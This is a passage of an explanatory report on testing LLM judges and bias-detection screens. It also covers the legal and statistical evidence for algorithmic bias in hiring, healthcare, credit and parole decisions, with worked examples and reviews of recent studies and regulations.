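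A good result in one domain shouldn't be taken as validation for the others. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) recommends testing a model in each domain separately and reporting how many it passes, with a statistical correction for the number of comparisons. The paper notes that this becomes impractical with hundreds of domains and suggests testing a representative sample of them.

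The builder should also present the same test cases in several wordings and formats. *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023) compared text with bar charts when people chose between a fairer model and a more biased one. The researchers suspect that text led people to choose the fairer model more often because written numbers make differences easier to calculate, while a bar chart draws attention to the largest bar. Women calculated the differences and chose the fairer model more often than men did. Even if a screen's input is numbers, its training labels may come from people who saw charts. The builder can train one version on judgments of text and another on judgments of charts, then count how often the two disagree about the planted cases.

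### When both answers are reasonable

A fresh panel can still mislead the builder if its rating form allows only one answer. A rater who sees a $4,000 pay gap but no record of who has worked there longer may find both "fair" and "unfair" reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It differs from disagreement between raters because a single person accepts both answers. A forced-choice form makes that person pick one, while a response-set form lets them mark every answer they find reasonable.

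Say that 20% of raters accept only "unfair", 50% accept only "fair" and 30% accept both. If people who accept both choose at random when forced, 20% + 15% = 35% of the panel will answer "unfair". On the response-set form, 20% + 30% = 50% will mark "unfair". Now take two LLM judges and put the same case to each of them many times. Judge A never marks both answers, and marks "unfair" 35% of the time. Judge B marks the same sets of answers as people do, in the same proportions, but always picks "unfair" when it would have marked both and has to choose:

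| | Answers "unfair" when forced | Marks "unfair" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 35% | 50% |
| Judge A | 35% | 35% |
| Judge B | 50% | 50% |

Judge A has no error and Judge B is off by 15 points when they are scored against forced answers, but the results reverse when they are scored against response sets. The difference matters if the company reviews every gap that at least half of people could reasonably call unfair. Judge B would send this case for review, as the panel would, but Judge A would not.

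Collecting more forced answers wouldn't help, because a panel in which 35% accept only "unfair" and 65% accept only "fair" would give the same result. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers can't be used to recover the set of answers each rater considers reasonable unless the form states what to do when there are several. A "maybe" option does this if the instructions reserve it for those cases.

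The tests covered 11 rating tasks, including judgments of toxicity and factual consistency. In the published version, which covers nine commercial models, judges chosen by forced answers performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by response sets. An earlier version compares eight judges of toxic comments. Forced answers ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh, while response sets ranked Mistral Small first. Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral's were.

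These reversals depend on simulated human responses. The datasets contained only people's forced answers, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who answered "not toxic", for example, would also have accepted "toxic". They tried a range of rates based on the models' own behavior, which varied from about 10% to 53% on one task. When the assumed rate was below roughly 20–30%, choosing judges with the best forced-choice measure, which compares the whole split of answers instead of the majority label, worked almost as well as using response sets. The experiments show that the ranking can reverse, but not how often it would for real people's judgments of fairness.

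A builder can check this with a small sample of ratings. In the simulation, 100 pairs of forced and response-set ratings were enough to estimate how one form translates into the other, and judges chosen with that estimate were nearly as good as those chosen with complete response sets. Response sets also let the company decide what to do with doubtful cases. If it wants to choose cases for review, it can send every case that many people could reasonably call unfair.

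### Replacing a rater

An employer who wants to use an LLM judge in place of people can ask a narrower question, whether the model is as good as one more rater. The alternative annotator test, from Calderon and colleagues, answers it with at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets aside one rater, say Ann, and compares both Ann's answers and the model's with those of the remaining raters. Let ρ_f be the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as Ann does, and ρ_h the share on which Ann matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count toward both. The model beats Ann if the data show, at the 5% significance level, that

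ρ_f > ρ_h − ε.

The allowance ε reflects the model's lower cost, and the researchers suggest 0.1 for comparisons with crowd workers and 0.2 for experts. They repeat the comparison for every rater, correcting for multiple tests, and the model passes if it beats at least half of the raters. On nine of the ten datasets in the study, at least one of six models passed with at least one form of prompt.

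Passing can mean very little for a fairness screen, because a model that never flags bias can pass. Suppose three perfect raters judge 100 slices and each flags the five that are biased. A model that always answers "not biased" ties with each rater on 95 slices and loses on five, so ρ_f is 0.95 and ρ_h is 1. With ε at 0.1, the model only has to beat 0.90, and 100 slices are enough for it to do so significantly against all three raters (p ≈ 0.012, still significant after the correction).

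Calderon and colleagues met a similar problem in ratings of how consistent summaries were with their sources. People gave the top score 89% of the time, and the model that ranked first also gave mostly top scores. Across all the summary ratings, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. The researchers propose giving rare labels more weight, which a screen's builder would also need to do.

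A newer procedure would catch the model that never flags anything. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one of three human answers on each item with the model's and measures how far the panel's chance-corrected agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. The three perfect raters never disagree, so the procedure allows no rise, and substituting the model's answers would cut their agreement from 1 to about 0.48.

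In one set of experiments, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of a model with a dataset, or 95 with the best prompt for each. Every model passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on a hate speech dataset. There is therefore little reason to expect a model that passes on one kind of judgment to pass on another.

Omar and colleagues also checked their test against photographs with known right answers, on which the average rater was 94% accurate. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. Agreement with the raters indicated accuracy well there because people rarely mistake what is in a photograph. The researchers warn that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with the raters, which is the danger when most raters overlook a bias.

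A model can also pass while ignoring a minority of the raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always copies the majority vote gets the best possible score on their measure. In the earlier example, where 26% of raters object to a harmful hiring tool, that model would approve the tool. Omar and colleagues found this problem in judgments of whether chatbot conversations were safe. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only one passed every test when they tested each of 13 groups separately, defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

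Both tests also depend on the quality of the panel. A model can easily beat careless raters. In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that even random answers could pass when agreement was below 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

### The cheap rivals

A screen that finds 70% of biased slices is worth using only if a simpler method doesn't find more. The obvious method to compare it with is a plain significance test. In Tupakula and Shamsuddin's scheme, every slice labeled "biased" must have a p-value below 0.05, so a program that flags every significant slice finds 100% of the biased ones. The trained model can't find more than that and could improve on the test only by raising fewer false alarms.

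A fair comparison gives each method the same reviewing time. If the screen flags 130 of 1,000 slices, the builder can compare them with the 130 slices that have the lowest t-test p-values. The overlap between the lists also matters. If 33 of the 35 biased slices the screen finds are also on the t-test's list, the company would be paying for raters, training and maintenance to find two more.

The 81 biased cases are enough to estimate sensitivity but may be too few to choose between methods. Suppose the screen finds 57 of them, the t-test finds 50, and 45 are found by both. The screen alone then finds 12, and the t-test alone finds five. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 14% of the time, so the result wouldn't yet justify the cost of the screen.

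The screen is supposed to have an advantage when demographic data are missing, and the builder can test that claim on a dataset with complete records. The builder hides everyone's race, runs the screen, and runs a fairness metric on race estimated from the other columns. The builder can also run the metric using race for only the people who might volunteer it, perhaps a third of them, and then use the hidden column to check which method came closest to the truth. The test could also include a clustering tool like the one in the Dutch audit, since it needs neither raters nor demographic labels.

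If a screen is meant to predict people's objections, the obvious alternative is a short survey. A company with 20 doubtful cases a year can ask 50 employees or applicants about each one, and may not need a model to predict their answers.

### A silent run and a reason to stop

To see how a screen handles real records, which planted cases can't show, a company can run it alongside its existing audits for several months without acting on its flags or showing them to the auditors. Auditors who saw the flags might follow them, as participants did in the experiment with biased hiring recommendations, and any agreement between the screen and the audits could then come from the screen's influence.

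The auditors need to review some of the slices that the screen passes. If they investigated only the 130 flagged slices, they would learn that 35 were biased but not how many others the screen had missed. A small spot check could be falsely reassuring. With 15 biased slices among the 870 that passed, a random sample of 100 has about a 16% chance of containing none.

A better plan is to mix the 130 flagged slices with a random third of the unflagged ones (290 slices) and not tell the auditors which slices were flagged. If the auditors find bias in five of the 290, the best estimate is that the screen missed 15 biased slices and has a sensitivity of 70%. Because five is a small number, the true number missed could plausibly range from about 7 to 31, which puts the sensitivity between about 53% and 83%. The silent run may have to continue until the range is narrow enough for a decision.

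Before seeing any results, the company should write down which results would stop deployment and who has the power to stop it. It might require the lower end of the 95% range for sensitivity to be at least 60% for every kind of bias and every affected group. It could also require the screen to find more biased slices than a t-test does with the same number of reviews. With 81 cases of a given kind, the screen would have to find at least 57 to meet the first condition.

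The company sets the numbers by judging how much harm it will tolerate, but it matters that it sets them before seeing the results. When Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance ε in their test, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset once ε exceeded 0.3, and nearly every one failed below 0.05. A developer who chose ε after seeing the results could therefore obtain almost any verdict.

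### Drift, clearance and tuning

A test result applies only to one version of a screen at one company at one time. The screen's error rates may change if the company later opens a warehouse, changes its pay scale or starts recruiting abroad. Adding new planted cases to the queue every few months would reveal a decline in accuracy that nobody would otherwise notice. If the screen predicts people's objections, the company also has to survey a new panel from time to time, because opinions change.

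Tupakula and Shamsuddin expect their screen to become more reliable as it learns from further feedback. That depends on which slices reviewers label. If they label only the slices that the screen flags, it will learn to raise fewer false alarms but get no examples of what it misses. The company should also test each retrained version as a new screen.

Reviewers may come to treat a pass as clearance. In the example, a slice that passes still has a 1.7% chance (15 in 870) of being biased, compared with 5% before screening. If 200 of the company's 1,000 slices were biased, the same screen would miss 60, and 7.7% of the slices it passed would be biased. A pass is no evidence about kinds of bias the screen can't detect. The display should read "not selected for review" and list the kinds of bias the screen was tested on, and auditors should keep investigating a random sample of passed slices.

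Developers have a stronger incentive to misuse the screen, because a flag can delay their product. A developer whose model is flagged can change something and submit it again. If the bias remains and each version has an independent 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7² = 51% after two attempts and 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% after five. Successive versions usually resemble each other, so the actual chance would rise more slowly. But a developer who learns what triggers a flag can do far better than chance. If raters overlook pay gaps below $7,500, as in the earlier salary example, cutting a gap from $9,000 to $7,000 may be enough for the model to pass.

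Tupakula and Shamsuddin suggest that a flag could automatically start retraining the flagged model if more balanced data are available. Even if nobody intends it, retraining a model until the screen stops flagging it would select for models that pass the screen, whether or not they are fairer.

A company can make it harder to tune a model just to pass the screen by recording every submission and reporting how many attempts came before the model passed. Developers need to know why a model was flagged so they can fix it, so the company can't keep everything secret. But it can keep one set of test cases that developers never see, use it only for the final version, and have someone outside the development team check that version with a method other than the screen.

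## What must be shown in hiring, healthcare and other automated decisions?

A screen can pass every test in the previous section and still produce no evidence that a court or a hospital board could use, because what counts as proof of bias differs by setting. In American hiring law, proof starts with how many people from each group applied for a job and how many were selected. In medicine, the usual question is whether equally sick patients receive the same care. In lending and parole, it is often whether mistakes fall more heavily on one group.

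### One vendor, 1,746 positions

The largest study of hiring software in actual use shows that much depends on how people are counted. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses four years of records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games measuring traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. About 42% of applications were not recommended, and hiring managers were unlikely to consider them.

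The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

Taken together, the records look reassuring. Among the four largest racial groups, Black applicants had the lowest recommendation rate, at 52.5%, and white applicants had the highest, at 58.3%. The resulting impact ratio of 0.90 is well above the four-fifths threshold. Pymetrics' own researchers had published a similar result.

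Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, because the federal guidelines apply job by job. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for testing hundreds of positions. They included only positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race.

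| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 0.5% |

About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact on Black people, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. If the models for the affected positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most-favored group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

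Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, even though 8 of the 48 positions tested had adverse impact on them.

None of this proves that an employer broke the law. The researchers had no independent measure of applicants' ability and did not know whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. They also saw recommendations, not final hiring decisions, and their findings may not apply to software that reads résumés. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues think this makes their totals too low, since it left many positions with too few people to test. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the ratio for any one position could be too high or too low, depending on who declined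 to answer.

### Why the counts matter

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, gives a simple illustration of how pooling hides a gap. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely recommends them for finance jobs, the two patterns can cancel out. Pooling can mislead even when Black applicants do worse in both jobs, as in this invented example:

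| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 630 of 900 (70%) | 240 of 300 (80%) | 0.88 |
| Finance | 20 of 100 (20%) | 315 of 700 (45%) | 0.44 |
| Both | 650 of 1,000 (65%) | 555 of 1,000 (56%) | 1.17 |

Most of the Black applicants applied for the job where most applicants get recommended, so their overall recommendation rate is higher. A rater who saw only the bottom row might suspect bias against white applicants. A rater who saw the finance row would probably notice the gap, but a program could also detect it by dividing 20 by 45.

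Percentages alone are not enough either. To decide whether a gap could be chance, Bommasani and colleagues calculate

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups together. The gap is significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction. Suppose a model recommends 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. With 60 white applicants and 30 Black ones, z is about 1.8, so the gap might be chance. With 600 and 300, it is about 5.7, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. A bar chart of the two rates would look the same in both cases, and so would the labels that raters gave it.

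A perception-trained screen can't replace these counts, and an employer that has them doesn't need a screen to find the low ratios. People's opinions could instead help the employer choose which selection criteria to investigate. For example, applicants might object that a game about risk-taking has nothing to do with moving boxes. Their objection gives the employer a reason to check that game first, although it doesn't show whether the game predicts performance.

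### Harms that group counts miss

Some unfairness in hiring doesn't follow race or sex, so an impact ratio doesn't measure it. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% were recommended for none of them. If every position had rejected the average 42% and the decisions had been independent, the figure would have been about 3%. One cause is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days. In rare cases, two employers used the same model, so an applicant rejected by one was certain to be rejected by the other.

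Employers that choose separately don't seem to leave an unusual number of people rejected everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies, and found about as many people rejected everywhere as independent decisions would produce. Detecting an excess requires records that follow the same person from one employer to the next, because no single employer's files show who was rejected elsewhere.

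Other faults appear only when someone tests the software. For Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, investigators sent identical CVs to identical job listings on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. Each platform gave the same CV different scores, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Each score might look reasonable to a rater who saw it alone, so a screen trained on labels collected one case at a time would not learn to detect the inconsistency.

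### New York's audit

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to obtain the yearly independent audit described at the start, publish a summary of it, and tell candidates that they use an automated tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios from selection rates if the tool selects people, or from the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample if the tool scores them. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though it may then have to defend that figure under other discrimination laws.

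*Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audit measures only disparate impact, and only by race and gender, so a tool that rejects most older applicants could still have perfect ratios. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance describes a vendor giving an auditor data from several employers, and that the sample calculation seems to combine it all. An auditor who combined pymetrics's data this way could have reported the reassuring 0.90 without examining the individual positions.

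Employers also have discretion over whether the law covers their tool, so when one publishes no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it is breaking the law or has decided that the law doesn't apply. In December 2025, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Enforcement may soon tighten. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the responsible agency, DCWP, as increasingly aggressive across its work, with more money and staff.

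A screen trained on human judgments of bias can't supply any part of this audit. The city requires ratios calculated from each person's recorded sex and race, and a prediction of what people would think of those ratios can't replace them. An employer could still use a screen on questions the audit leaves out, such as whether a job advertisement puts off older readers.

### The four-fifths rule without its guidelines

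The federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, which are not law, may soon be withdrawn. As the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins explained in July 2026, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still allows people to sue over a disparate impact, meaning a practice that disadvantages a group whatever the employer intended. The plaintiff must show that a particular selection procedure causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the procedure is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Withdrawing the guidelines would remove an accepted method for proving this, but employers would still face liability.

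The EEOC's published agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records that allow selection procedures to be analyzed by race, sex and ethnicity. That proposal matters more for finding bias, because people can still compare selection rates without the guidelines, but not if employers stop recording who applied. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the commission's vote in July began the process of ending the yearly workforce reports, but that employers must still file them until there is a final rule.

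Other parts of the federal government are retreating from disparate impact. In June 2026, the Justice Department accused the EEOC of violating civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers to consider race, as CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers* reported. The department argues in a legal opinion that disparate-impact liability should reach only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", according to Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a disparate-impact case on its way to the Supreme Court could affect employment law.

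On either reading of the law, a label from a perception-trained screen is weak evidence. If a disparity is enough to start a case, the plaintiff needs counts of outcomes by group. If the plaintiff must also show probable intent, a crowd's impression that a salary table looks biased is no evidence of the employer's motives. An LLM judge that finds remarks about applicants' age in interview reports would be more useful, because it gives a court statements to examine.

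A screen also creates records. Ogletree Deakins warns that the other side in a lawsuit may be able to obtain an employer's candid assessment of its own practices, and advises employers to involve their lawyers. A company that runs a screen every month and ignores its flags may be creating evidence that it knew about problems and did not address them.

Several states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that California's regulators apply existing discrimination law in full to automated hiring, so an employer can't escape liability by blaming the software. California legislators are considering further testing and transparency requirements. According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), an Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits discriminatory use of AI in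 employment decisions and requires employers to give notice when they use AI.

A screen has its clearest potential legal use in California. Under Civil Rights Council regulations that took effect in October 2025, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim and to the employer's defense, as are the quality of the testing and the employer's response to the results. An employer could present a screen as part of its testing. But a screen with unknown sensitivity would be weak evidence, and a flag that nobody followed up could harm the employer's case more than having no screen.

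### Equal need in healthcare

The four-fifths rule is a poor guide in medicine because groups differ in how sick they are. Suppose that a program chooses which patients see a specialist:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sick | 100 | 200 |
| Referred | 150 | 150 |
| Sick and referred | 90 | 120 |
| Share of sick patients missed | 10% | 40% |

The program refers both groups at the same rate, so the impact ratio is 1. But it is four times as likely to miss a sick patient in group B as one in group A. To find this out, the hospital has to know which patients were sick, including those the program did not refer.

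Medical records may understate how many sick patients were missed. If doctors never diagnosed 50 of the 80 missed patients in group B, the records would show 150 sick patients and 30 missed, a miss rate of 20% instead of 40%. The hospital could correct for this by examining a random sample of patients who were not referred, but not by asking more people to review the existing records.

The Department of Health and Human Services issued the main American rule on such tools in 2024, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It prohibits hospitals and others that receive federal health funding from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care. As issued, it also gave them until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination.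 Like the hiring guidelines, it is an agency rule, so a later administration can rewrite it without Congress.

The duty to search depends on a tool's inputs, which may not reveal its effects. A hospital that searched its software for programs that use race would have missed the cost-predicting algorithm described earlier, which did not use race. A screen trained on human judgments of bias might also miss such an algorithm, because raters tend to accept inputs that look relevant.

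Perceptions of bias are better evidence when a program writes to patients or about them. In *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases in large language models*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) had physicians, health-equity experts and consumers rate the answers that Google's language model Med-PaLM 2 gave to medical questions. Raters checked for several kinds of bias, including stereotypes, information that is inaccurate for some groups, and failure to challenge a prejudiced assumption in the question. They also compared answers to questions that differed only in details such as the patient's identity. The researchers conclude that this approach finds biases that narrower evaluations may miss, and that it needs raters with different backgrounds and expertise.

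One kind of rater would not be enough. A health-equity expert may recognize an outdated formula that adjusts kidney function for race, which most patients would not. A physician might miss that an answer about diabetes is condescending to poor people, while a patient may notice it. If a builder merged their answers into a majority label, the label would probably reflect the views of the consumers, who are the cheapest to recruit.

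A screen trained on separate labels from each group could sort thousands of chatbot answers or clinical notes and send the doubtful ones to the right reviewer. This seems feasible within one specialty, since a model has recognized stigmatizing words in childbirth notes, but a hospital would have to test the screen again in every other specialty.

Even an accurate screen for biased language can miss unfair medical advice. A polite, inclusive answer can still tell one group of patients to go home when they need treatment. The hospital can check for this by changing the patient's race or sex in otherwise identical questions and having physicians compare the recommendations.

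### Credit, benefits and the European rules

A lender has a problem similar to the hospital's. It learns who repays only among the people it approves, so it can't easily tell whether it has been rejecting creditworthy applicants from one group. People who look at a chart of its approvals don't know either. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just below its cutoff and compare the groups' repayment rates, or look for records of whether rejected applicants repaid loans elsewhere.

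The European Union's AI Act treats software for recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits as high-risk. The companies that supply it will have to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

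A supplier might use a screen trained on human judgments of bias for a first look at its data. It could not rely on the screen to meet the duty, because few people noticed the bias in the photographs used to train the facial-expression program.

The harder problem in Europe is that many companies hold no data on ethnic origin. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets suppliers of high-risk systems process this sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary. The supplier must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not share it, and delete it after correcting the bias.

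Under these conditions, a supplier whose perception-trained screen could find ethnic bias without data on anyone's ethnicity would have trouble arguing that it needed that data. A supplier that believed an exaggerated claim about its screen might therefore give up the data that would have revealed the bias. Testing the screen on complete records with the sensitive attribute hidden, as described earlier, would provide evidence of whether it can find bias without that attribute.

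Some public bodies can avoid holding the data themselves. In the Dutch student grants case, the auditors got counts by origin from the statistics office, so the grants agency did not have to keep a record of each student's background.

### What happens after a flag

Finding a bias helps only if somebody then decides differently. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested whether warning users about an AI system's bias makes them fairer. They asked 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, to grant or deny parole to people described in profiles based on the COMPAS records. The researchers added photographs to the profiles and adjusted them so that candidates of each race and sex were equally likely to have reoffended.

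Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The AI was simulated, and its advice was right exactly half the time for every group. The researchers generated the charts at random, with half showing high bias and half low.

Daish and colleagues measured each participant's bias as the absolute gap between groups, for example between the shares of Black and white candidates denied parole. They report that the charts significantly reduced most of these gaps compared with unaided decisions. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Participants found the version with charts harder to use, rating its usability 65 out of 100, compared with 76 for deciding alone.

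The result is much weaker than it looks, because participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts. Small samples produce large gaps by chance. Someone who tossed a coin for every candidate would have no bias at all, but with only four Black and four white candidates, the two denial rates would still differ by 27 percentage points on average. With 16 of each, the average difference would be 14 points. The last row of the table gives these figures for each condition:

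| Average gap in the share denied parole | Alone (8 decisions) | With AI (16) | With AI and chart (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between races | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Between sexes | 22.9 points | 18.8 points | 11.7 points |
| Expected from coin tosses | 27.3 points | 19.6 points | 14.0 points |

The gaps between races shrank almost exactly as they would have if every participant had decided by coin toss. The researchers report that a simulation they ran beforehand showed no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but this is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. Real participants follow more consistent rules than a coin toss, which produces smaller chance gaps, so some of the measured gaps may reflect real bias, but the experiment can't show that the charts reduced it.

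A second reported benefit has a similar weakness. The share of participants' parole denials that were correct, meaning the person did reoffend, rose from 45% when they decided alone to 63% with the charts. But half of the candidates had reoffended, so anyone who denies parole at least once and is right more than half the time overall must also be right in more than half of their denials. An average of 45% is therefore odd alongside an overall accuracy of 60%. It may come from participants who denied parole to very few or none of the eight candidates in the round.

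A better experiment would give every participant the same number of decisions in each condition and measure whether they consistently favor one group. It would also use an AI system with a real bias. In this experiment, the charts had no connection with the advice, so participants who tried to compensate for the bias they saw would have been correcting an error that didn't exist.

For now, an employer or a parole board has little reason to expect that sending a flag to the person making the decision will fix the problem. It would be safer to send it to someone who can suspend the tool, obtain the missing counts and change the rule that caused the gap. That person would then need to remeasure the gap on new cases, with enough people in each group to distinguish a real improvement from chance.
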